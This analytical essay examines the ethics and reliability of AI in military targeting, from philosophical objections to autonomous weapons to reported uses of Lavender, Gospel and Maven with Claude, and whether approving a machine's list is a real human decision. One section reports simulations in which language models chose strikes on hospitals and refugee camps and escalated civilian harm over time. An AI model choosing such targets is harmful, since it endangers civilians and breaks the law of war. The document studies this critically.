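Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report and in later essays that killing a person is acceptable only if someone recognises the target as a human being and deliberates about ending his life. He argued that a machine cannot do this, because it only matches measurements to a profile. He concluded that a soldier killed by a machine is treated as a data point, which wrongs him even if he was a lawful target.

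The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a more legal version of the argument. He argues that people cannot automate the application of some laws, because those laws are meant for humans to interpret. Due process, for instance, includes a right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to a reasoning human being, and no one can make such an appeal to a machine.

Sparrow returned to the subject in 2016, drawing on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war an attacker must stand in a personal relationship to the people he attacks and treat them as subjects. Sparrow argued that when a robot picks the target, in a sense no one decides whether that person should live or die.

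One objection is that ordinary weapons fail this test too. A gun crew that shells a map reference never thinks about the particular men in the trench, who have nobody to appeal to. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, reviewed the debate in 2019 and concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

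Skerker and colleagues add a dilemma for Sparrow. If the robot is only a tool, it cannot come between an officer and the person she kills, any more than a rifle can. If it is enough of a moral agent to come between them, it can also recognise its target as a person, and Sparrow's objection no longer applies. They also note that a machine which reliably held its fire when soldiers surrendered would in one clear sense treat them with more respect. Sparrow answers that some weapons are evil in themselves, however many people they spare. But the usual examples, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot's bullet need not cause.

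These replies seriously weaken dignity as an objection to robots that shoot at uniformed soldiers, but much less as an objection to software that decides who is an enemy. A uniformed soldier is a target because he is openly a soldier, which nobody needs a hearing to establish. The man in the SIPRI example, whom software flags for his daily habits, is in effect accused, and he lacks the appeal to a reasoning person that Asaro describes. A commander can provide it if she considers the evidence about him, but not if she sees only a score and a location.

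The dignity argument therefore plausibly applies to machine nomination and the analysis behind it when the targets are people, but not to software that counts trucks. Ranking is harder to judge, because sorting people by a score looks degrading but human staffs have long done something similar. In 2003 the US military issued playing cards of the most wanted Iraqis, with Saddam Hussein as the ace of spades. If ranking people as targets insults them, it does so whether a machine or a staff officer does the ranking.

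### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 article, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser described a racist who enlists because he longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country is fighting a just war against that group's army, and he kills only lawful targets. Many people feel that something is wrong with sending him, even though he kills nobody a better man would have spared. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that the problem must be his reasons for acting. They found the same concern in Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's inner attitude as well as his conduct.

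Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, which probably require some kind of conscious experience. Machines that lack them act for no reasons at all, so, like the racist, they cannot kill for the right reasons.

Purves and Jenkins later stated the main difficulty themselves, in their article with Skerker. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. The argument succeeds only if soldiers must have good reasons, rather than merely avoid bad ones. The racist's case seems to support the weaker requirement, because people are disturbed by his hatred, which a machine does not have.

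A commander who approves an attack acts for her own reasons, so her approval should answer the objection. Whether it does depends on the information the software gives her. If it reports eleven army trucks in the middle shed, the trucks are her reason for approving the strike, just as they would be if a human analyst had counted them. If it reports only that the depot scores 0.91, she cannot say what about the depot justifies an attack. A high score is a good reason to examine the depot next, but a poor reason to bomb it when nobody knows what went into the score. This argument therefore doesn't count against analysis that produces facts people can check, and it counts against ranking only where the rank replaces the commander's own reasons.

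### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues think that all three of these arguments identify a real problem but locate it in the wrong place. They begin by asking why soldiers may kill each other. On the traditional view, called the *moral equality of combatants*, soldiers on both sides have the same permission to attack each other, whichever side has the just cause. Skerker and colleagues explain this permission as part of a contract. By joining the armed forces, a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked, but only in relation to enemy combatants who follow the rules, and in return he gains permission to attack them. No soldier signs such a contract, but the claim is that we can treat soldiers as accepting the exchange because both sides need it to defend their own people.

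The next step in the argument is that such a permission to kill makes sense only for a *duty-bearer*, someone who can understand duties and restrain herself because of them. To do this, she must understand what a life is worth to the person living it. People understand this because they have plans that matter to them and know that they will die. On this view, a machine has no such plans or knowledge, even if it follows every rule of war perfectly, so soldiers cannot give it permission to kill them.

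An officer cannot pass her own permission to kill on to the machine either, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's financial papers may not send them to another firm. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon against soldiers therefore wrongs them even if they were lawful targets, much as she would by sending a pack of trained dogs to kill them. Long-range missiles differ because an officer who fires one from a submarine does the targeting himself and can understand how serious it is, even if he never sees the people he kills.

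The contract argument has large gaps. When a critic objected that a simple autonomous weapon is only the means by which an officer kills, its proponents agreed. The argument therefore applies only to machines sophisticated enough to follow the laws of war unaided, which nobody has built. A drone that could recognise surrender would breach the contract but a crude one that attacked anything shaped like a man would not, and hardly anyone who opposes killer robots would want the line there. The argument also assumes that soldiers are volunteers and leaves conscripts to a separate argument, though conscripts have fought in most large wars.

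Even a sound version of this objection might not justify a red line. The authors take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save, and they offer it mainly to explain why many people find the weapons grotesque. One of the three admits that he does not find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

Human approval answers this argument more cleanly than it answers the others. A commander who chooses the target is using her own permission to kill, and she may use software to help her choose, as an accountant may use a calculator. If she signs whatever the software proposes, she is closer to handing over the decision, like an accountant who sends the papers to someone else.

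The point also applies to civilians, who on this account accept the risk of incidental death only from people who weigh their lives with proper reluctance. A commander may therefore use software's estimate that six civilians would die in a strike, but may not let the software decide that six deaths are acceptable. The contract does not cover the earlier work of photographing a yard or counting what is in it.

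### Unreliability

The most widely shared objection is that present machines make too many mistakes. A red line drawn for this reason, like Amodei's, no longer applies once the machines are good enough, and some people think there should then be a duty to use them.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is identified. As evidence of how badly soldiers can behave, he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or their property. Strawser, who later co-wrote the argument about right reasons, argued in 2010 that commanders must not expose their own troops to unnecessary lethal risk. He was defending aircraft with remote human pilots, but the principle also applies to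 autonomous weapons if they do the job equally well and there is no other objection to them.

How plausible this is depends on the kind of mistake. Skerker and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an *empirical* mistake. One who knows what he should do but reacts too slowly, or misses because he is tired, makes a *practical* mistake. One who knows all the facts but misjudges what to do makes a *moral* mistake. They expect that future machines could make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes, since machines can process more data and react faster. This forecast leaves open whether machines would make fewer moral mistakes.

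Arkin's comparison of a soldier alone with a machine alone also leaves out the option of using both together. Wood and Rebera describe security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. In an autonomous weapon, the same error might have killed the person. A reviewer who caught three in four of the truck detector's errors on the busy road would reduce them from about two an hour to one every two hours. But the review requires time and a working radio link. Wood and Rebera also warn that a person in the loop may understand the system too poorly, or trust it too much, to step in when needed.

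Of the six arguments, the one from reliability applies most evenly along the chain. Human approval reduces the harm from a bad machine but does not remove it, because the approver may believe a false report. But reliability varies more with the task than with the step. An army can check a machine's count of trucks against photographs, but it cannot easily find out how many of the men its software labelled as fighters really were fighters. When software ranks targets, there is often no correct order to compare its ranking with, so it is unclear what an error rate would measure. Someone who cares only about reliability should therefore accept some uses of machine analysis now and reject others.

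### Soldiers who can refuse

Leaders who plan a crime need other people to carry it out, and sometimes those people refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. At My Lai in 1968, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between US soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they continued. An army of autonomous weapons would carry out the orders of whoever controlled it, which would remove a check on massacres and coups, and perhaps on wars in general. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, lists making wars or killings more likely among the main objections to such weapons.

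People also refuse on a much smaller scale. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. The shot would have been legal. Wood and Rebera argue more generally that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants and still miss something that raises doubts about attacking them. Designers cannot train it on every such detail.

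Soldiers usually obey, however. When the commander of a German police battalion let his men opt out of shooting Jewish civilians at Józefów in 1942, only about a dozen of some 500 did so at first, and the massacre went ahead. A machine with legal limits built into its software would reject such an order every time, but whoever controls the software can change the limits, and a ruler who wanted a massacre would have every reason to do so. With human soldiers, he has to persuade or frighten thousands of people, and he cannot be sure of succeeding.

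This argument rests on consequences, but it can still support a strict prohibition, because the government that most wanted an exception would often be the one the rule was meant to restrain.

Requiring human approval restores a person who can refuse, so this argument applies more specifically to full autonomy than the other arguments do. It still counts a little against automating the rest of the chain, because many people besides the commander worked on the depot strike and any of them might have objected. If software does everything up to approval, a ruler needs far fewer people willing to take part. The people it replaces may also be the ones who know most about the target. An analyst who has watched the yard for a week may have noticed that families sleep there, while the pilot has only an order and a location. That is a reason to keep some human analysts, even if they use very good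 software.

### What the public accepts

Sparrow has cited public hostility as support for his view that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. The most detailed recent evidence on public opinion comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries and quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much they leave to the machine. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries and the simple average of all nine.

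| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identify potential targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
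| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

Respondents in every country rated full autonomy lowest, but its rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain. In Taiwan it reached 5.06. The average rating was about 0.2 points lower for identifying targets than for finding supply routes, and another 0.5 points lower for full autonomy. Respondents rated machines that find targets for bombers almost as highly as machines that jam radios.

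Respondents also rated their agreement with a more general statement, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet Germans gave the fully autonomous system 4.15, on the acceptable side of the midpoint. The wording may be one reason. The question about that system describes a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which may bring to mind vehicles or missiles more than people. Jungherr and colleagues think principled opposition would probably be more visible if the question described an offensive weapon.

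Across the six military uses of AI in the survey, a respondent's belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes. More hawkish respondents were also more supportive. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support across all six uses, but it was associated with lower ratings for the fully autonomous system. Oddly, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they did not want their country to go without something so powerful. These are correlations from a single survey, so they do not show what causes what.

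The averages probably overstate support a little because they leave out people who gave no ratings, and people with stronger principled opposition were more likely to give none. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they were unable to assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel. It also had no question about ranking targets, or about software that picks out individuals by their habits, where concerns about dignity are strongest.

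We cannot conclude from these numbers that machine killing is wrong, because people may dislike something for bad reasons or accept it without much thought. Skerker and colleagues say such data need critical assessment before anyone treats them as decisive. If the ratings counted as moral evidence, they would also count against Sparrow, since eight of the nine publics lean slightly towards accepting the fully autonomous system.

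Public opinion has a small place in the law through the Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and says that in cases treaties don't cover, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners against autonomous weapons often invoke it. The survey supports their general principle more strongly than it supports their objection to a particular weapon.

It is better evidence about politics. A government proposing to ban full autonomy would be building on a distinction its voters already make, but to ban machines from nominating targets, it would have to persuade people who see little difference between a machine finding a target and a machine finding a road.

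### How far each argument reaches

Of the six objections, only unreliability applies with much force at every step, and it lasts only as long as the machines perform poorly. Among the more permanent objections, dignity reaches furthest up the chain, but only when the targets are people. In the last two columns of the table, a person approves every attack.

| Argument | Engagement without approval | Machine prioritisation | Machine analysis |
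|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Yes, for errors the deployer could not foresee | Partly, if nobody can explain the order | Partly, if nobody can explain the error |
| Dignity | Yes, when people are the targets, though many accepted weapons share the fault | Partly, if the approver sees little more than a score | Yes, for software that infers from habits who is an enemy; no, for counting trucks |
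| Right reasons | Yes, if soldiers need good reasons and not merely the absence of bad ones | Only if the rank replaces the commander's own reasons | No, if it yields facts that people can check |
| Martial contract | Only for very sophisticated machines that target people | No, if a person really chooses the target | No |
| Unreliability | Yes, until machines are good enough | Yes, but errors are hard to define | Yes, for tasks that machines do badly or nobody can check |
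| Soldiers who can refuse | Yes | Weakly, because fewer people take part | Weakly, because analysts may know what others do not |

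## How machines nominate and rank targets

Software nominates people and buildings as targets in much the same way. It measures certain features of every candidate, combines them into a score, and lists every candidate that scores above a threshold. A rule then sorts the list, and staff review the entries in that order.

A hypothetical system for finding members of an armed group gives a man 40 points if he shares a chat group with a known member, 10 for each time he has changed phones this year, and 30 if he regularly visits a building the group uses. Analysts choose these values and set the threshold at 60. A man who shares the chat group and has had three new phones scores 70 and goes on the list. He might be a courier for the group, or a member's cousin who repairs phones.

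Machine-learning systems usually work out the points from examples. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a tool that the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence division, presented in February 2023. It uses *positive unlabelled learning*: the military supplies records of people it already suspects, and the algorithm searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. That population includes both civilians and members the military has not found, and nobody has labelled which are which. This is partly why it is so hard to measure how many civilians such a system flags.

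A score of 70 means that the man looks more like the examples than someone who scores 60. It can be read as a 70 per cent chance of membership only if somebody has checked that about 70 per cent of people with that score turned out to be members.

### An invented list

Suppose that 100,000 people live in a district and 3,000 of them are fighters. The system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. The list then contains 2,700 fighters and 970 of the 97,000 other people, so about a quarter of the names are wrong. Officers who want to find more fighters could lower the threshold until the system flags 95 per cent of them, but it would then also flag 3 per cent of everyone else.

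| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 2,700 | 2,850 |
| Others on the list | 970 | 2,910 |
| Total names | 3,670 | 5,760 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 26% | 51% |
| Fighters missed | 300 | 150 |
| Review time at 20 seconds a name | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| Review time at ten minutes a name | 612 hours | 960 hours |

The loose threshold adds 2,090 names, of which only 150 belong to fighters. So 93 per cent of the added names are wrong, a much higher share than in the whole list, because the fighters who were easy to recognise were already included under the stricter threshold.

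As with the truck detector on the busy road, the cause is that real targets are a small share of what the software examines. This share is called the *base rate*. If only 1,000 of the inhabitants were fighters, the strict threshold would produce 900 correct names and 990 wrong ones.

The problem is greater when the people sought are very rare. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly scored people in Pakistan by their phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups. Suppose there were 100 couriers among ten million phone users. Even if a system found all of them and wrongly flagged only one other user in a thousand, it would list about 10,000 innocent people. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that Skynet was probably only one part of the targeting process. Even so, other staff would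 have had to remove nearly all the names on such a list.

Accuracy claims are also easy to misread. Under the strict threshold, the system classifies 98.7 per cent of the district's inhabitants correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify about 97 per cent correctly. For an army that plans to attack people on the list, the relevant figure is the share of listed names that are correct, which here is 74 per cent.

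### The value judgements in a list

Before anyone can train such a system, someone has to decide who counts as a member of an armed group. A group that also governs territory employs police officers, rescue workers and payroll clerks. The law permits attacks on members of the group's armed wing and on people who take a direct part in hostilities, but it can be hard to say where the armed wing ends. In practice, whoever selects the training examples decides where to draw that line. If the examples of members include rescue workers, the system will flag similar people, and its designers may count those results as successes.

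The threshold for listing someone as a target depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *W* the harm of wrongly listing a civilian, and *M* the harm of missing a fighter. Listing the person has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). The threshold should be 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90 per cent if wrongly listing a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter. More data can improve the estimate of *p*, but people have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

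In the invented district, officers who choose the loose threshold accept almost 13 more wrongly listed people for each additional fighter listed. That might be reasonable if analysts only use the list to decide whom to investigate, but it would be very hard to defend if the people listed were usually bombed. The law of war also limits the choice, because attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

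The more weight a ranking rule gives to a target's importance, the more doubtful the names it can put at the top. Suppose one man is 95 per cent likely to be a foot soldier and another is 60 per cent likely to be a battalion commander. If the staff sort by certainty, the foot soldier comes first. If they consider a battalion commander ten times as valuable a target and multiply value by probability, the suspected commander comes first, with a score of 6 against 0.95. Importance may itself be a guess, since some systems predict a person's seniority in an organisation from his contacts, as Nadibaidze and colleagues explain.

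Staff could also sort the list by who is easiest to find tonight, or by how few civilians are nearby. Each rule is a different policy about whom to attack. The choice matters most when reviewers can't get through the whole list. With 100 hours and ten minutes per name, they would reach 600 of the 3,670 people on the strict list, and the sorting rule would determine which 600.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

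Two Israeli systems have drawn public attention to these questions. Lavender helps to build profiles of people, and Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) does the same for fixed targets such as buildings, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute. An earlier system, Fire Factory, helped to plan air strikes on Gaza in 2021. The Israeli military and some of its intelligence officers give conflicting accounts of how staff have used Lavender and Gospel since October 2023.

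The officers spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation appeared in +972 Magazine in April 2024. According to Fortune's summary (2024), they said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person shared with known militants. The training data included some civil defence workers. At one point as many as 37,000 people were on the resulting list. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims.

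Longreads (2024), quoting the investigation, adds that early in the war the army did not require officers to check why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, to confirm that the person was male, before authorising a bombing. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name. According to The Conversation, another Israeli officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

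The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement from June 2024, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database for organising existing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people the army may attack. The IDF says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that army rules forbid analysts to rely on either tool alone. An analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

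The two accounts are compatible on some points. The IDF's statement explains what its procedures require, but staff can ignore procedures under pressure, so it doesn't refute the officers' testimony about what they did. However, a few anonymous officers may not have known how other units worked, and outsiders cannot question them. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

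The evidence that Israeli intelligence has used software to score people is better, because some of it comes directly from senior officers. The Unit 8200 official said in the February 2023 talk that the tool was "for finding new terrorists" and was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that it is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine". Its signs of suspicion could include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. These are poor signs in a war that forces civilians to flee their homes. If the army measured the system's error rate in peacetime, the figure probably understated the wartime rate.

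The IDF's statements about Gospel also differ from one another. Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes one that describes automatic tools used "to produce targets at a fast pace" and to make recommendations to a researcher, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. The later account denies that the tools generate targets on their own. The two statements differ mostly on when a suggestion becomes a target. If an analyst begins with a building that Gospel has proposed, Gospel has at least partly nominated it, whether or not the army calls it a target yet.

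Press reports cited by Human Rights Watch say Gospel's target categories include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army allegedly attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If those reports are right, more accurate software would not solve the problem with power targets, because a system that identified them perfectly would still list legally protected buildings. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". He also warned against jumping to conclusions about systems that nobody outside the Israeli military had examined.

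*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, takes a position between the IDF's and its critics'. It argues that Lavender's list of 37,000 names could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if the army had enough analysts to investigate each name. But bringing data together is not the same as analysing it. If one analyst needed a working day to investigate each name properly, 100 analysts would need 370 working days to get through the list.

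### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

More is publicly known about how the American system, Maven, works. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Maven had over 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

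It is less clear whether Maven ranks the targets themselves. CSIS describes it ranking the aircraft or weapons that could carry out a given strike. Claims about ranked targets in Iran come mainly from two unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) reports their account that, during preparations for the war, Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Senior US officials confirmed part of this on the record. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, they said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. It is still unclear whether Maven set the priorities or applied an order that commanders had given it.

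The Decoder cites a Guardian report that Maven also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is accurate, the software both ranks targets and drafts part of the case for attacking them.

Accounts of Claude's role in Maven disagree. Responsible Statecraft repeats the view of Bloomberg's sources that Claude is central to the system. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude is an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had a language model. The article, which draws on the Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, says Claude coordinates other modules and makes them easier to use, but does not recommend targets directly.

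Both views could be right, because planners may depend on Claude every day even if other software produces the scores. A former chief technology officer for Maven, quoted by CSIS, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. If a planner asks such a model which detections matter most, its answer is a ranking, whatever the military calls the module. Measuring Claude's influence on the choice of targets would require records of what planners asked and what they did with the answers.

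### The pace of strikes

US forces hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. But planners had prepared many of these attacks beforehand, so we can't tell from this rate how long anyone spent on each target. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of 8 April that put the total above 13,000 over the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar CSIS estimate of between 300 and 500 a day after the first three weeks.

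O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, dates the 13,000 figure to the end of the first month, which would raise the average to more than 430 a day. The White House date is probably right, because Vision of Humanity also gives a total of 13,000 as of 9 April and attributes it to US Central Command.

The Israeli campaign in Gaza may have been faster. Grey Dynamics' *Israeli Military AI* attributes the figure of more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days to the Israeli military, which is about 440 a day in a much smaller territory. That figure is second-hand, and comparing it with the American one is risky because one army may count a compound as a single target while another counts each building. The totals also include targets that people found without AI.

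Careful review would be possible even at 340 targets a day. Spending an hour on each would take 43 people working eight-hour shifts, and spending ten minutes on each would take about seven. Whether an army has enough reviewers depends on how it uses the staff time that software saves. If it keeps its analysts and gives them fewer routine tasks, each target could get more attention than before. If it replaces 2,000 people with 20, reviewers will have less time for each target unless the number of strikes also falls.

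Faster nomination has usually led to more strikes. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli officers have publicly credited their tools with producing in days a number of targets that used to take much longer. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an Israeli military software unit, says everyone from headquarters to the pilot used the same system and data in the 2026 campaign. Both corrections and mistakes can therefore reach the pilot immediately.

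The number of targets is also a poor measure of success. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, said armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. An ordering rule can put the most valuable of 13,000 targets first, but commanders still have to decide whether destroying them would end the war.

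### Published claims about accuracy

The claim that Lavender is 90 per cent accurate comes from the unnamed officers who spoke to +972 in April 2024. Many later articles repeat it without adding independent evidence. The figure most naturally means that about one marked person in ten was not a militant, or 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. If it meant instead that Lavender was right about nine in ten militants and nine in ten civilians, a far larger share of the list would be wrong. In the invented district, such a system would list 2,700 fighters and 9,700 other people.

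The figure also depends on what the officers counted as an error. If civil defence workers were among the examples of militants, a checker might have counted another one as a correct match. The IDF has made the opposite claim without giving a percentage. It told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, raised accuracy and "minimised collateral damage", according to the NZ Herald.

American claims concern recognising objects in images, a simpler task that is easier to check. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote Frank Whitworth, the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said some time before September 2024 that the models his agency used "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking. In the quoted remark, he gives no error rate and does not discuss whether a detected object is a lawful target. Newsmax reported in April 2026 that the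 Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

A strike in Syria in 2019 shows why detection is not enough. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of detection would have counted Maven's result as a success because there was a vehicle, even if all three men were civilians.

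Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased. This counts against the claim that better detection automatically protects civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because more frequent strikes or looser rules could also have caused it.

### How language models choose targets

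Lavender and Maven's image software look for people or objects that match examples. A language model can also recommend what to attack, which is a different task. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three general-purpose models on this task: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. He ran 30 simulations of an air war with each model, which played six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The menu offered five kinds of military target, five kinds of "dual-use" target (such as bridges and power stations) and five kinds of civilian target (including a hospital and a refugee camp).

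| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets were rare even for LLaMA, given that the countries could take up to 252 actions in each run. But the legal ban on attacking civilians applies even if such attacks are rare. With only 30 runs for each model, the averages are uncertain. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini.

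The models also chose more harmful targets as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use strike a typical death toll from three past attacks, such as five for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall uses these rough death tolls to compare choices, not to forecast deaths.

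The results cover unmodified models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how newer models would choose or how Claude behaved inside Maven. A real targeting system should also have a no-strike list that removes hospitals before anyone asks for a recommendation. Drinkall compared the models only with one another, so we don't know whether human officers would have done better in the same game.

The differences between the models could still matter for Maven. Drinkall argues that when an army chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. The Pentagon has been looking to replace Claude, and Newsmax named Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible suppliers. If the replacement weighs civilian harm differently when planners ask what to strike first, the order of targets could change without any commander changing the rules.

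## Whether approving a machine's list counts as a human decision

A ban on full autonomy protects people only if whoever approves an attack can recognise a wrong target and stop the strike. American policy largely assumes they can. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped scrutiny because it is wrongly presumed to preserve the human role. Several research teams have tested how people respond to a machine's advice about targets, and their results differ.

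### What approval needs

The man who scored 70 did so because he shares a chat group with a known member of an armed group and has had three new phones this year. An officer who has to approve an attack on him needs enough time to examine his case, and how long that takes depends on what she has to check. She can compare a photograph of a tank with a reference picture in seconds, but she might need a day to find out why a man keeps changing phones.

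She also needs evidence that is independent of the machine's output. If the file contains only his score and a summary by the same software, she can read it for an hour without finding anything that would expose a mistake. An informant who knows that the man repairs phones could settle the matter by telling her so.

A competent officer must understand both the enemy and the software that produced the list. If she knows that a quarter of the names are wrong, she will read each file differently than if she thinks the list is almost perfect. Wiggins (2026) adds that people who use AI models must understand how the models shape their ethical decisions.

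Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. She isn't free if her superiors expect a fixed number of approvals a day, or if she has to justify every rejection but no approvals. She should also be free to reject lawful targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity. In his illustration, human analysts find a hundred lawful targets a year and software finds fifty a day. An officer who may reject only the unlawful targets no longer decides whether the other attacks are worth making.

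### Experiments with civilians

Automation bias has an opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, was extensively tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

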